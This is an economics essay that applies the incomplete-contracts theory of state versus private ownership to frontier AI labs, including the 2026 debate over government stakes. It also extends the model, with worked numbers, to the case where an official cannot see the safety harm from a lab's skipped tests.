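# Ownership Models of Firms and Unobservable Catastrophic AI Risk

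## Why ownership is thought to affect safety

The economic theory of ownership concerns who should have the final say over an enterprise's assets. Economists have used one branch of it to study when a government should run services such as prisons, schools, hospitals and rubbish collection itself, and when it should pay a private firm to do so. In 2026 politicians and executives began to ask the same question about frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Private shareholders own the leading American labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the question is whether state ownership would make such labs safer.

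"Safer" here means a lower catastrophic AI risk, which is the chance that an AI system contributes to mass death, a loss of human control, or damage on a national scale or larger. Much of the public argument over ownership has instead been about who gets the money.

### The 2026 debate over state ownership

In early March 2026, during a quarrel between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Altman immediately added that he did not know, and Futurism reported that he thought a government project unlikely on the current trajectory. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* quotes him as also saying that a close partnership between governments and the companies is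 very important.

The case for a state project is older than Altman's remark. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on safety grounds that a start-up could not withstand the foreign espionage that advanced AI would attract, and that the country would need government to secure "a sane chain of command". The journalist Spencer Ackerman also cites danger in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he calls for the state to take over the companies outright and likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

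In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in stock into a public fund. He mainly argues that the public should share the proceeds of AI because the companies trained their systems on humanity's collective knowledge. But he also mentions the fear that AI could come to function independently of people, with catastrophic consequences. His plan would give the government voting shares and equal representation on each board, enough to block decisions it judged harmful. He introduced a bill for the plan in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would force companies with other lines of business to split off their AI work and is unlikely to become law. The LPE Project, a forum for left-leaning legal scholars, reports that Altman met Sanders and agreed in principle with some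 public ownership, though not at 50%.

In July, according to press accounts of a Financial Times report, OpenAI was said to have proposed giving the US government a much smaller stake, 5% of its shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based its figure on the company's March valuation of $852 billion and described a new public wealth vehicle that would hold the shares without paying cash for them. The talks were at an early stage, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) noted that OpenAI had first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) suggested that OpenAI wanted better relations with the administration and less public hostility, which are political motives rather than safety ones.

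President Trump has since told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. But in the same interview he flatly said no to nationalising the frontier labs, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. Federal stakes in companies are no longer unusual. By late November the government held shares or similar rights in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

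Opponents of state ownership object to partial stakes as well as full nationalisation. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft" nationalisation. He rejects both, arguing that they replace competition between firms, which is how markets find out what works, with political decisions. He would address concerns about AI through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. In *Who should own AI?* (2026), the columnist Vikram Khanna responds to two economists who had made a case for nationalising parts of the industry, arguing that the state should act as referee rather than player and set up protected settings for testing new tools. Kalash (2026) warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a state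 that owns part of a lab may investigate it less aggressively, and would accept public stakes only if a separate fund held them, with its votes capped or suspended.

These proposals differ in what they would move into public hands. Shares carry a claim on profits and usually votes, but a deal can separate the two. The passive fund that Kalash describes would collect income and decide nothing. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, one of the deals on the Cato list, instead gives it control, through a veto over certain corporate decisions. Sanders would take both income and control. A 5% holder with ordinary votes would get a little of each, but the other shareholders could outvote it on any safety question. The economists who developed the theory of ownership consider control the part that matters.

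### Why gaps in contracts make ownership matter

A justice ministry that needs someone to run a prison can put a warden on the public payroll or sign a five-year contract with a company. Suppose, unrealistically, that the ministry could write a complete contract, one that covered everything it cares about, including the training of each guard, the response to a fight, the procedure in a flood or an epidemic, and the penalty for every lapse. The warden and the company would then work under the same clauses for the same rewards. The prison's owner would have nothing left to decide, and the ministry would get the same result either way. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) start from this benchmark in *The Proper Scope of Government*.

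Hidden behaviour alone does not change that conclusion. The ministry may be unable to see how hard the warden works, and may have to design his pay to motivate him, but it faces the same problem whether he is a contractor or an employee. Economists had studied such problems at length before anyone had a formal account of ownership. A contract is complete in their sense if it provides for every event that could occur, even if one party knows things the other does not.

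Such events come up all the time under real contracts, which are ambiguous and leave out important things, as Hart (2017) observes in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. In 1983, he and Sanford Grossman tried to work out what distinguishes a firm from a contract between two firms. They proposed that owning an asset means having the right to decide how it is used wherever no contract has settled the matter, and they called this the residual control right.

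A prison contract might fix the number of beds and the price but require only "adequate" supervision. The warden could then replace trained guards with cheaper recruits without breaching the contract. If his company owns the prison, he makes the change and keeps the saving, while prisoners and the public bear the extra violence and escapes. If the state owns the prison, he needs approval from an official, who can weigh the saving against the violence and refuse. The outcome differs, even with the same prison, warden and contract, because a different person has the right to decide what the contract leaves open.

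The same veto also discourages improvements. If the warden is a private contractor and thinks of a better way to prevent escapes, he can hold the idea back until the ministry agrees to pay for it, and so he gets a good part of its value. If he is a public employee, he needs permission to use the idea, and the ministry can adopt much of it and hire somebody else to carry it out, so he has less reason to think of it in the first place. State ownership therefore weakens the motive to improve as well as the motive to cut corners, and an argument for it based only on reduced corner-cutting is incomplete.

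Rules for a frontier lab also leave gaps. They can require a particular test before the lab releases a model, but they can hardly settle in advance how long it should keep testing when the results are ambiguous, how much computing power it should give to safety research when a competitor is about to launch, or which odd behaviour in a partly trained system should stop the training. Those decisions fall to whoever holds the residual control rights. Hart and colleagues remark that one can read any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract between the state and the firm it regulates. On that reading, Khanna's referee writes the contract and the shareholders make the decisions it leaves open, so his dispute with the advocates of nationalisation is about how much those decisions matter and who would make them better.

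Under this definition, the owner is whoever has the right to use the asset, no matter who holds the title. If the state owns a prison building but sells a company the right to operate it for some years, Hart and colleagues treat the company as the owner for that period. Ownership also gives rights over things, not people. Hart gives the example of a power station that buys the coal mine next door. The purchase is worth little if only the old manager can run the mine. A government that took over a lab would acquire data centres, code and trained models, but the researchers could still leave, and the harder they were to replace, the less control the government would have gained.

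### What the parties can see and what they can prove

Contracts may leave out guards' competence, even though everybody cares about it, because nobody thought to include it or because no court could enforce the clause. Economists call a fact verifiable if a party can prove it to a court, so that a contract can depend on it. The number of guards on the night shift is verifiable because the payroll records it. A fact is observable if the parties to the deal can see it, whether or not they could prove it to anyone else. A warden and an official who visits every week may both know that the new guards are bad at calming quarrels, but neither could prove to a judge how bad they are.

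Hart and colleagues treat quality as observable but not verifiable. In their model, the warden and the official both see how much effort went into cutting costs, how much money it saved and how much harm it did, but neither can prove any of this to an outsider. The contract therefore cannot protect quality, so it matters who owns the prison. The official still knows what he is being asked to give up when the warden proposes cheaper guards, so the two can bargain over it sensibly.

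Unobservable facts differ from facts that are merely hard to prove, though people often call both "hard to measure." A fact may be unobservable to the official because the warden is hiding it, for instance that half the recruits failed a background check. This is private information. Or nobody may know it, including the warden, such as whether the locks would hold in a kind of riot the prison has never had. This is shared ignorance. An AI lab could present all of these cases. Whether it ran an agreed test is verifiable. An official who sits in its managers' meetings may see plainly whether they took the result seriously but be unable to prove it in court. A worrying experiment that the lab has told nobody about is private information. The probability that a new model would contribute to a catastrophe may be a case of shared ignorance, if nobody inside or outside the lab knows how to estimate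 it.

### Two theories and what they assume

In the theory of control rights, safety is a kind of quality that contracts cannot fully specify. A private owner keeps what he saves by cutting costs and ignores any resulting harm to quality that the contract doesn't cover. A public manager needs permission to make changes and so takes the harm into account, but has weaker incentives both to cut costs and to improve quality. In the model, which the next section sets out, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. State ownership is clearly better when cost cutting does serious damage and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to pursue them as private contractors do. Advocates of state labs emphasize the damage from cost cutting. Thierer's case rests on innovation, but he means new products and competing firms,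 whereas the improvements relevant to safety would be better tests, better security and more controllable systems.

A budget constraint is soft when managers expect their funder to rescue a failing project instead of letting it close. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea from the state enterprises of socialist economies, whose losses the authorities habitually covered. The effect on safety could go either way. A lab with no fear of bankruptcy has less need to rush a release, but its managers also have less reason to abandon a reckless or hopeless line of work, since somebody else will pay for it. Managers can expect a rescue even without state ownership. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could help attract investment in AI computing by guaranteeing loans, as The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI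 infrastructure* reported. Altman then denied that the company had or wanted guarantees for its data centres, and PC Gamer quotes him as saying that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. Kalash, who has the same worry, would attach a rule of no automatic rescue to any public stake.

The control-rights results depend on three assumptions that Hart and colleagues state explicitly but that are harder to defend for a frontier lab. First, the owner sees quality after the fact. The official learns how the cheaper guards affected the prison, even if he can't prove it. Second, harm is limited. An extra saving never does more damage than it is worth, which rules out untrained guards harming society by more than their low wages save, and both sides can always pay what they owe. Third, the government is benevolent, meaning its official wants what is best for society. The paper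 later drops this assumption to consider politicians who take bribes or trade public jobs for votes.

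## The standard model of public and private provision

Hart and colleagues model two people, a manager who runs the prison and an official who buys the service on society's behalf. The two sign a contract for a basic service at a price, P₀, which is a fee if the manager is a private contractor and a wage if he is a public employee. The contract is vague enough that he can later change how he runs the prison without breaching it. Hart and colleagues ask how hard he will look for changes, and what kind.

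He can put effort e into finding ways to cut costs, such as hiring cheaper guards, which usually damage quality. He can put effort i into finding ways to improve quality, such as a better method of preventing escapes. The benefit to society, B, and the cost of running the prison, C, are then

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service. c(e) is the money saved by cost cutting, b(e) is the harm that cost cutting does to quality, and β(i) is the gain from quality improvements, net of their cost. All of these are measured in dollars, including the harm to quality, which does not appear in any accounts. The manager bears C himself, and his effort costs him a further e + i.

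Returns to effort diminish, so the manager finds more savings in his first week of looking than in his tenth. One more dollar of effort produces an extra saving of c′ and an extra harm of b′. He stops when one more dollar of effort would gain him only a dollar. His share of the gain depends on who owns the prison.

### Who has to approve a change

Cheaper guards and better escape prevention both change how the prison operates, and only its owner can approve such changes. Once the manager has his ideas, he and the official can bargain over them, and Hart and colleagues assume that they split the gain from an agreement equally. That gain depends on what each would get without an agreement.

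If the manager owns the prison, he hires the cheaper guards without needing the government's agreement, so he keeps the whole saving, c(e), and society bears the harm, b(e). He doesn't improve escape prevention until the government agrees to a higher price. They therefore bargain only over the gain from that improvement, β(i), and he gets half.

If the state owns the prison, the manager needs the official's approval for both ideas, so the two negotiate over the harm from cheaper guards as well as the saving. The net value of all the manager's ideas is c(e) − b(e) + β(i). But the official could replace him and have a successor carry out part of his ideas at ordinary pay. Hart and colleagues write λ for the share of the gains that only the original manager can deliver, which is 1 if he is irreplaceable and 0 if the official can do without him altogether. The two bargain over that share alone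 and split it equally, so he gets λ/2 of the total.

### What the manager chooses

If the contract could specify effort, the two sides would choose the levels that are best for society, counting all gains and harms in full. Economists call this outcome the first best. The conditions below determine the effort levels in that case and under each form of ownership.

| | Cost-cutting effort e | Quality effort i |
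|---|---|---|
| First best | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private ownership | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public ownership | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too much because he does not bear the harm b′, so it is missing from his condition. He also puts too little effort into quality, because half the value of each improvement goes to the official. The public manager takes the harm into account, but he receives at most half of any gain, and less if the state can replace him, so he puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality.

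The figures in this numerical example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let the saving be c(e) = 20√e, and let every dollar saved do 50 cents of harm, so that b = θc with θ = 0.5. Let the public manager be irreplaceable, with λ = 1. One more dollar of effort saves c′ = 10/√e. At the first best, the saving net of harm, c′/2, equals one, which gives e = 25. The private owner ignores the harm and increases effort until c′ equals one, at e = 100. The public manager counts the harm but gets only half of the net saving, so he stops when c′/4 equals one, at e = 6.25.

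| | Effort e | Saving c | Harm b | Net gain c − b − e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Private ownership | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Public ownership | 6.25 | 50 | 25 | 18.75 |

Private ownership does twice as much harm as the first best, and public ownership does half as much. Some harm is optimal because the model treats money saved as a benefit like any other. The private owner's shortcuts are worth adopting once he has found them, since they save 200 and do only 100 of harm, but he puts too much effort into finding them. His last dollar of effort saved one dollar and did 50 cents of harm, and his total effort of 100 equals society's entire gain from the shortcuts, leaving no net benefit. In this form, the model does not include disasters.

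Setting b = θc drops Hart and colleagues' assumption that b is convex, meaning that each further dollar of effort does at least as much harm as the one before. Here each further dollar does less harm, because b is a fixed proportion of a saving with diminishing returns. The three solutions still hold because c − b also has diminishing returns. Hart and colleagues loosen the condition in much the same way in one of their propositions, where they let b approach c.

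The example can also include quality improvements worth β(i) = 20√i. If the public manager is irreplaceable, quality effort is the same under both forms of ownership and adds a net 75 to each, for totals of 93.75 under public ownership and 75 under private. If the official could get half the value of the manager's ideas without him (λ = 0.5), the public total would fall to about 55 and private ownership would be better. The totals are equal when λ is about 0.74.

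With λ at 0.5, however, the public prison still has higher quality. Its quality improvements are worth 50 and its cost cutting does 12.5 of harm, while the private prison's improvements are worth 100 and its cost cutting does 100 of harm. Private ownership produces more total surplus only because it saves so much more money. The model ranks ownership by total surplus, but the question about frontier labs is which ownership is safer, and the two rankings can differ.

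### The five propositions

Hart and colleagues state their general results in five propositions.

- Proposition 1: a private owner puts more effort into cutting costs than is best for society, and less into improving quality.
- Proposition 2: a public manager puts too little into both. His quality effort is lower than a private owner's unless he is irreplaceable, in which case the two are equal.
- Proposition 3: private ownership is better if cost cutting does little harm. It is also better if there is little scope for cost cutting in the first place and the public manager is replaceable.
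- Proposition 4: public ownership is better if the harm from cost cutting nearly cancels the saving and, in addition, either the public manager is close to irreplaceable or quality improvements matter little.
- Proposition 5: costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

Proposition 5 is ambiguous about quality because the manager can also put effort into improving it. If the manager could only cut costs, public provision would always cost more and be better. In the example, with λ at 0.5, private quality is higher than public quality when each dollar saved does less than about 30 cents of harm.

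Hart and colleagues sort real services by these conditions. They favour private refuse collection because a careless crew does little damage. They also favour private design and manufacture of weapons. Cost cutting could do serious harm there, but the state can write precise performance requirements into the contract, and innovation matters a great deal. They would keep foreign policy public because a government changes its mind too often to renegotiate with a contractor each time. They would also keep the armed forces public, because a company with nuclear weapons could refuse to use them in an emergency, or threaten to use them, unless the government paid. A general could attempt the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It must wait for a clear breach of contract before it can remove a company, which might be too late. Ackerman's comparison of AI with a weapon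 of mass destruction could therefore support either private or public ownership, depending on whether a lab is more like an arms manufacturer or an army.

The model favors public prisons, but Hart and colleagues admit that the evidence is thin. They report that private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mostly because they paid guards less. A Tennessee state evaluation found 214 injuries to prisoners and staff at a private prison over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two public ones. The state played this down because the prisons might record injuries differently. In a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico, the private one did better. Two decades later, the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) said that federal authorities were ending their use of private prisons partly because a US Justice Department report had found worse conditions there.

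Some scholars object to the theory itself. *Is public ownership or privatisation better* (2025), a World Inequality Lab working paper, rejects as "evidence-free assertions" the claims that private contractors invariably reduce costs and innovate more than public employees, at least where the government can set the terms by regulation. Part of this objection is consistent with the model, in which ownership would not matter if the government could set every term, because the contract would then be complete. But the objection does apply to λ. In the model, public employees are less motivated because the state is assumed to be able to take their ideas and replace them, and the paper that presents the model does not measure how often the state does so.

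### An AI lab in the model's terms

Each part of the model has a counterpart in a frontier lab.

| Symbol | In a prison | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| e | Looking for ways to cut costs | Looking for safety work that the rules allow the lab to skip |
| c(e) | Wages saved | Time saved, and computing power freed for other uses |
| b(e) | Extra violence and escapes | Hidden danger that no contract or regulation covers |
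| i | Looking for better methods | Safety research |
| β(i) | Better security and rehabilitation | Better tests, better security and more controllable systems |
| λ | How hard the warden is to replace | How hard the lab's leaders and researchers are to replace |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would eventually do most frontier training. It argues that the partnership's clear lead over rivals would reduce the incentive to cut corners on safety, which is a claim about e. It also concedes that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than private development. In the model's terms, the partnership would give up some of the motive to innovate in return for less cost cutting, which is worthwhile only if safety research would not suffer much.

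The value of λ in a lab is hard to guess. A few researchers may be nearly irreplaceable, which in the model would make their incentives for safety research almost as strong in a state lab as in a private one. But Hart and colleagues assume that only the state wants to buy the manager's service. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that an AI researcher who disliked working for the government could take his ideas to a rival or foreign company.

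A lab's chief executive usually doesn't own it, unlike the contractor in the model. Hart and colleagues think that the temptation to cut costs survives this, since managers and shareholders can divide the savings between them and still ignore the harm. A nonprofit would be under less pressure, but Hart doubts that making a private prison a nonprofit would fully solve the problem, because it could spend what it saves on higher salaries. The history of the labs seems to bear out the doubt. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded both companies, and argue that market incentives then turned them towards protecting investors. (This Sanders is Nathan, not the senator.)

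The paper also compares only full public and full private ownership, while most of the 2026 proposals fall in between. Schmitz's *Partial Privatization and Incomplete Contracts* uses the same kind of model and concludes that joint ownership by the state and a private party can be best, because it softens the disadvantages of full public ownership. That gives some theoretical support to Senator Sanders's half share, but not to a 5% stake that other shareholders can outvote.

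### Customers who cannot judge safety

The prison contractor's only customer is the state, whereas a frontier lab sells mainly to businesses and the public, and the state influences it mainly through regulation. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, discusses an electricity company in the same position and suggests viewing the government's contract with it as an attempt to regulate its dealings with consumers. The reasoning about cost cutting still applies, because the owner keeps whatever he saves in ways the regulation does not forbid.

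The model's account of quality improvement applies less well to AI labs. The private contractor in the model works on better escape prevention because the official will pay him half its value. An AI lab has no official to pay it for a more controllable system. Customers will pay for some safety improvements, such as an assistant that does not leak their files, but they will pay little for a lower chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. If the lab captures less than half of β, its advantage over a state lab shrinks. In the numerical example with λ at 0.5, the private lab does better than the state lab only if it captures more than about a third of the value of its safety improvements.

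Hart and colleagues find that competition can help. They consider an extreme case in which consumers buy the service directly and can judge its quality, and many suppliers compete at every level of quality. If a supplier cuts costs at the expense of quality, his customers notice and pay him less by exactly the value they have lost. If he improves the service, they pay him more by the full value of the improvement. He therefore takes full account of c, b and β, and private provision achieves the first best without government help.

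The supplier bears the harm only through the price customers will pay, so the result fails if customers cannot see the harm. Hart and colleagues make this point about health care, where patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has withheld treatment to save money and so do not leave when it does. They are more optimistic about schools, which they believe parents can judge. A lab's customers are like the patients, because they can tell within minutes whether a model writes good code but not whether the lab skipped a test for dangerous behaviour. Even customers who knew would pay less only because of the danger to themselves, and most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on people who had bought nothing.

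Competition between labs could also make cost cutting worse. When a warden saves on wages, society can spend the money on something else. When a lab launches a month early, part of its gain is revenue taken from rivals, which does not benefit society. A private lab would then have a stronger motive to save time than the social benefit, c(e), justifies. The paper does not cover this case, because its contractor has no rivals after signing.

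### The assumptions and where they enter

Four assumptions matter most when one applies the model to AI. Hart and colleagues assume on page 1132 that the official perfectly represents society. They specify in a footnote that he cares about everyone's welfare except the manager's, because one manager has hardly any votes. If he gave the manager's welfare equal weight, the two could reach the first best, presumably because he would no longer try to keep the gains from the manager's ideas for the public. Public ownership is thus weak in the model partly because the official bargains hard for taxpayers.

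The condition c′ − b′ ≥ 0, on page 1134, means that extra cost cutting never does more harm than it saves. Hart and colleagues call this an important substantive assumption, since a contractor's cost cutting could in principle violate it, and add that the case it rules out is easy to analyse. Hart's 2003 article uses a slightly harsher version, in which each dollar of effort spent on shaving quality yields less than a dollar after subtracting the harm, so the best amount of such effort is none. This seems closer to the safety shortcuts that worry people about AI labs, but it still leaves out shortcuts whose harm is many times the saving.

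Hart and colleagues assume on page 1135 that neither side has a wealth constraint, but they drop this assumption when they discuss foreign policy. A private State Department could charge the government heavily for every change in policy, and a contractor who could not pay for that power in advance would be taking money from the public.

The remaining assumption, also on page 1134, is that effort, savings and harm are observable but not verifiable, so the two sides cannot share costs by contract either. Dalen and Moen's *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible* allows cost sharing and also lets private managers spend money on perks for themselves. Cost sharing is realistic for a lab, because an auditor can check a bill for computing power much more easily than the quality of a safety test. Under cost sharing, a lab would keep only part of each saving, so it would have less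 reason to look for savings.

Theorists have a deeper objection to treating a fact as "observable" but "not verifiable". If both sides know the fact, a clever contract may be able to make them reveal it. In his Nobel lecture, Hart uses the power station and the coal mine to explain such a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. The mine's manager announces her cost of supplying coal, and the station may challenge the figure as too high and name a lower one. If it does, she pays a large fine to a third party and is then offered a price halfway between the two figures. She would accept only if she had lied, because at her announced cost she would lose money. If she accepts, the station collects the fine, and if she refuses, the station pays a fine itself. Neither side gains by lying or by making a false challenge, so the manager tells the truth and ownership isn't needed to get the right result.

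Hart knows of no real contract that works like this. He does not blame judges, since good ones would learn to enforce such schemes if businesses wanted them, and he concludes that people are less rational than the models require. For a lab, the scheme would also need an official who knew enough about a skipped safety test to challenge the lab's account of it. Ordinary bargaining in the model needs the same knowledge, because an official cannot weigh a shortcut against a harm he does not know about. Schmitz attributes the theory's main shortcomings to this assumption of symmetric information. In *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* (2023), he argues that it leaves economists unable to explain why bargains fail after the contract is signed, and he shows that when one side knows more, ownership matters even if the parties can write incentive contracts.

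## What changes when the owner cannot see the harm

In the standard model, the state owner protects quality by refusing changes that do too much damage. He can do this because he sees the damage, as Hart and colleagues assume throughout. That assumption is hard to defend for a frontier lab, where an official may see how much time and money a shortcut saves but learn nothing about the danger it creates. Hart and colleagues do not work out that case, so the derivation below extends their model to cover it.

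### Who knows what about a skipped test

Suppose a lab wants to skip a six-week test for dangerous behaviour so it can release a model before a competitor does. The official who oversees the lab knows how much time this would save. There are three possible cases, depending on what he and the lab know about the harm.

The official and the managers may both see the harm without being able to prove it, as in the standard model. In that case, the official has watched earlier versions of the AI model misbehave and understands the risk about as well as the managers do.

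The harm may instead be private information, known only to the lab's staff. For example, an engineer might have run a short version of the test last month and posted the alarming result in a chat channel that the official does not read. The lab's shareholders may not know about it either, nor may its chief executive if the engineer kept quiet. In the model, the owner's lack of knowledge makes little difference to a private lab, because he ignores the harm even when he knows about it.

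There may also be shared ignorance, where nobody sees the harm. The planned test would not detect the behaviour that matters, and no one has designed a test that would. The managers and the official could exchange every document they have and still not know how dangerous the model is.

A real lab will usually be in more than one of these positions at once. Its staff may have a few worrying results that the official has not seen, and no idea how to turn them into a probability of catastrophe. The cases are still worth separating, because better access to the lab would let the official see the engineer's result but would not produce the test that nobody has designed.

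### A state owner who sees only the savings

Take a public manager who brings the official an idea for cutting costs. The official sees the saving, c(e), but not the harm, b(e). Suppose for now that he approves on savings alone, treating harm he cannot see as if it were zero. He then thinks the two of them are sharing a gain of c(e), when the true gain is c(e) − b(e). As before, they bargain only over the share λ that needs the original manager, and they split it equally, so the manager gets (λ/2)c(e). He looks for savings until one more dollar of effort brings him only a dollar:

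(λ/2)c′ = 1

When the official can see the harm, the condition is (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1. When the official cannot see it, b′ drops out, leaving (λ/2)c′ = 1. The private owner's condition, c′ = 1, already omitted the harm, so the two forms of ownership now differ only by the factor λ/2.

The table below again uses c(e) = 20√e, harm of θ for every dollar saved, and an irreplaceable public manager (λ = 1). It adds a second case in which each dollar saved causes $1.50 of harm, which Hart and colleagues exclude by assumption.

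| Harm per dollar saved | Owner | Effort e | Saving c | Harm b | Net gain c − b − e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Private | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| $0.50 | State, official sees harm | 6.25 | 50 | 25 | 18.75 |
| $0.50 | State, official does not see harm | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| $1.50 | Private | 100 | 200 | 300 | −200 |
| $1.50 | State, official sees harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.50 | State, official does not see harm | 25 | 100 | 150 | −75 |

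When the official cannot see the harm, damage under state ownership doubles in the milder case and rises from zero to 150 in the severe case. In both cases it is still half the damage under private ownership. The official can no longer use the state's veto sensibly, but the public manager still has a weaker motive than a private owner to look for savings.

The private figures for the severe case also assume that the official does not see the harm. If he did, he would pay the owner to drop the shortcuts, since they harm the public by more than they save. The two would split the gain, leaving the owner with $1.25 for every dollar of savings he found and agreed not to use. The owner would therefore search harder, raising his effort from 100 to about 156. No harm would occur, but society would lose the 156 he spent finding shortcuts in order to be paid not to take them. This resembles the company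 with nuclear weapons that could charge the government for restraint.

### Why an uninformed official can do better

At 50 cents of harm per dollar, the net gain under state ownership is 18.75 when the official sees the harm and 25 when the official does not. In the second case two errors cancel, so the net gain is the highest that society could achieve.

When the official can see the harm, a public manager takes it into account and also gives up half of the remaining saving, so he puts too little effort into cutting costs. When the official cannot see the harm, the manager ignores it but still gives up half the saving. Losing half of each dollar saved has the same effect on him as a 50-cent charge for the harm. That charge matches the harm only if each dollar saved does 50 cents of harm, rather than, say, 20 or 90.

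The general result is easier to see with a single symbol for incentive strength, s, the share of a visible gain that the manager keeps. It is 1 for the private owner and λ/2 for the public manager. When nobody counts the harm, the manager's condition is s·c′ = 1, and in the example this gives

saving = 200s

harm = 200sθ

net gain = 200s(1 − θ) − 100s²

The net gain is highest when s equals 1 − θ, where θ is the harm done per dollar saved. An irreplaceable public manager has s = 0.5, which is optimal when θ is 0.5. With such a manager, the net gain is higher when the owner cannot see the harm than when the owner can, provided each dollar saved does less than about 67 cents of harm. Above that point, it is lower. If the harm is hidden and exceeds 75 cents per dollar saved, the net gain is negative, so society would be better off if the manager never looked for savings.

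This is not very reassuring, because the extra 6.25 of net gain comes with 25 more of harm, and harm is always higher under the uninformed official than under the informed one.

### A state lab in a race

Ownership affects the harm, 200sθ, only through s. If a state lab's managers kept the whole of any visible gain and nobody saw the harm, the state lab and the private lab would take the same shortcuts and do the same damage. If the harm were hidden but the managers kept only part of the gain, the two labs would still differ. They would also differ if the managers kept the whole gain but the official could see the harm, because he would then refuse the worst shortcuts.

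Race pressure is the most plausible way for a state lab to reach that point. A government that built a national AI project to stay ahead of a foreign rival would presumably promote and fund the people who delivered results early, which would give them more reason to hurry than public managers on a fixed wage are usually thought to have. The government would easily see that the lab had saved a month, but not that it had done so by skipping tests. If the government valued its lead more than investors value an early launch, s could exceed 1. With s at 1.5 and 50 cents of harm per dollar, a state lab would do 150 of harm, compared with 100 in the private lab. Advocates of a government project who stress the contest with foreign rivals are therefore relying on a motive that could undo part of the safety case for state ownership.

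The gap can also close when the manager of a private firm owns little of it. The private owner in the model manages the firm himself and keeps every dollar he saves. A chief executive who holds few shares keeps less, unless the board sets his pay to restore the incentive to save.

### When the official suspects harm he cannot see

An official who approves on savings alone is naive. He may not know how much harm a particular shortcut does and still have a view of how much such shortcuts usually do. Call his estimate of the harm per dollar saved θ̂, and suppose that he and the manager split the gain as he estimates it. The manager's condition becomes

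(λ/2)(1 − θ̂)c′ = 1

as long as θ̂ is below 1. If the estimate is zero, this is the naive official's condition, and if it is correct, this is the informed official's condition. If θ̂ is 1 or more, the official expects every shortcut to do at least as much harm as it saves, so he vetoes all of them and the manager stops looking.

The official's estimate of harm can be right on average but wrong for particular labs. Suppose that each dollar saved by shortcuts causes 50 cents of harm in four labs out of five and $1.50 in the fifth. The managers know which kind of lab they run, but the official does not. The average harm is 70 cents, so he approves shortcuts everywhere, but fewer than he would allow the four safer labs if he could identify them. With λ = 1, the average net gain is 6.75 per lab. It would be 15 if he could tell the labs apart, because he would veto the fifth lab's shortcuts and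 allow more at the others. If half the labs were of the dangerous kind, the average harm would equal the saving and he would have no reason to approve any shortcuts. Each safer lab would then lose the net gain of 18.75 that an informed official would have allowed.

Under state ownership, an official's prior belief can decide whether a lab takes hidden risks or none. A new minister who had read different experts would be enough to move the lab from one to the other, even if nothing about the lab itself had changed.

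Under private ownership, the official can do much less about his suspicion. In the model, he would have to pay the owner at least as much as a shortcut saves to get the owner to give it up. In practice, he would try to forbid the shortcut, which amounts to rewriting the contract, and he could do that only for shortcuts he can describe in advance and prove afterwards.

*When Should the Government Own the Physical Assets Needed to Provide Public Goods?* (Schmitz, 2024) reaches a related conclusion about a government and a non-governmental organisation that work together on a public service, where only the organisation learns how good the service is. Public ownership becomes more attractive when high quality is relatively unlikely, and ownership by the organisation becomes more attractive otherwise. The best owner therefore depends on how likely people thought high quality was before anyone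 found out. In the case of AI, two people could accept the same theory of ownership but disagree about nationalising a lab because one thinks careful labs are common and the other thinks they are rare.

### Safety work that earns nothing

Effort to improve quality, i, falls for a simpler reason. In the standard model, managers work on improvements because the official will pay them part of the value. An official who cannot see an improvement will not pay for it under either form of ownership. So if the improvement is a lower chance of catastrophe that no test can detect, a manager who cares only about money puts no effort into it.

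In the standard model, the best safety argument for private ownership is that private owners improve quality more. That argument fails when nobody can see the improvements, because owners are then not rewarded for them. In the earlier example with a half-replaceable public manager (λ = 0.5), private ownership was better overall, with a total of 75 against about 55. If nobody can see either the harm or the improvements, the private total falls to zero and the public total to 18.75. Public ownership is then better because the public manager's weaker incentives lead him to do less damage, and private ownership no longer produces larger improvements to offset its greater harm.

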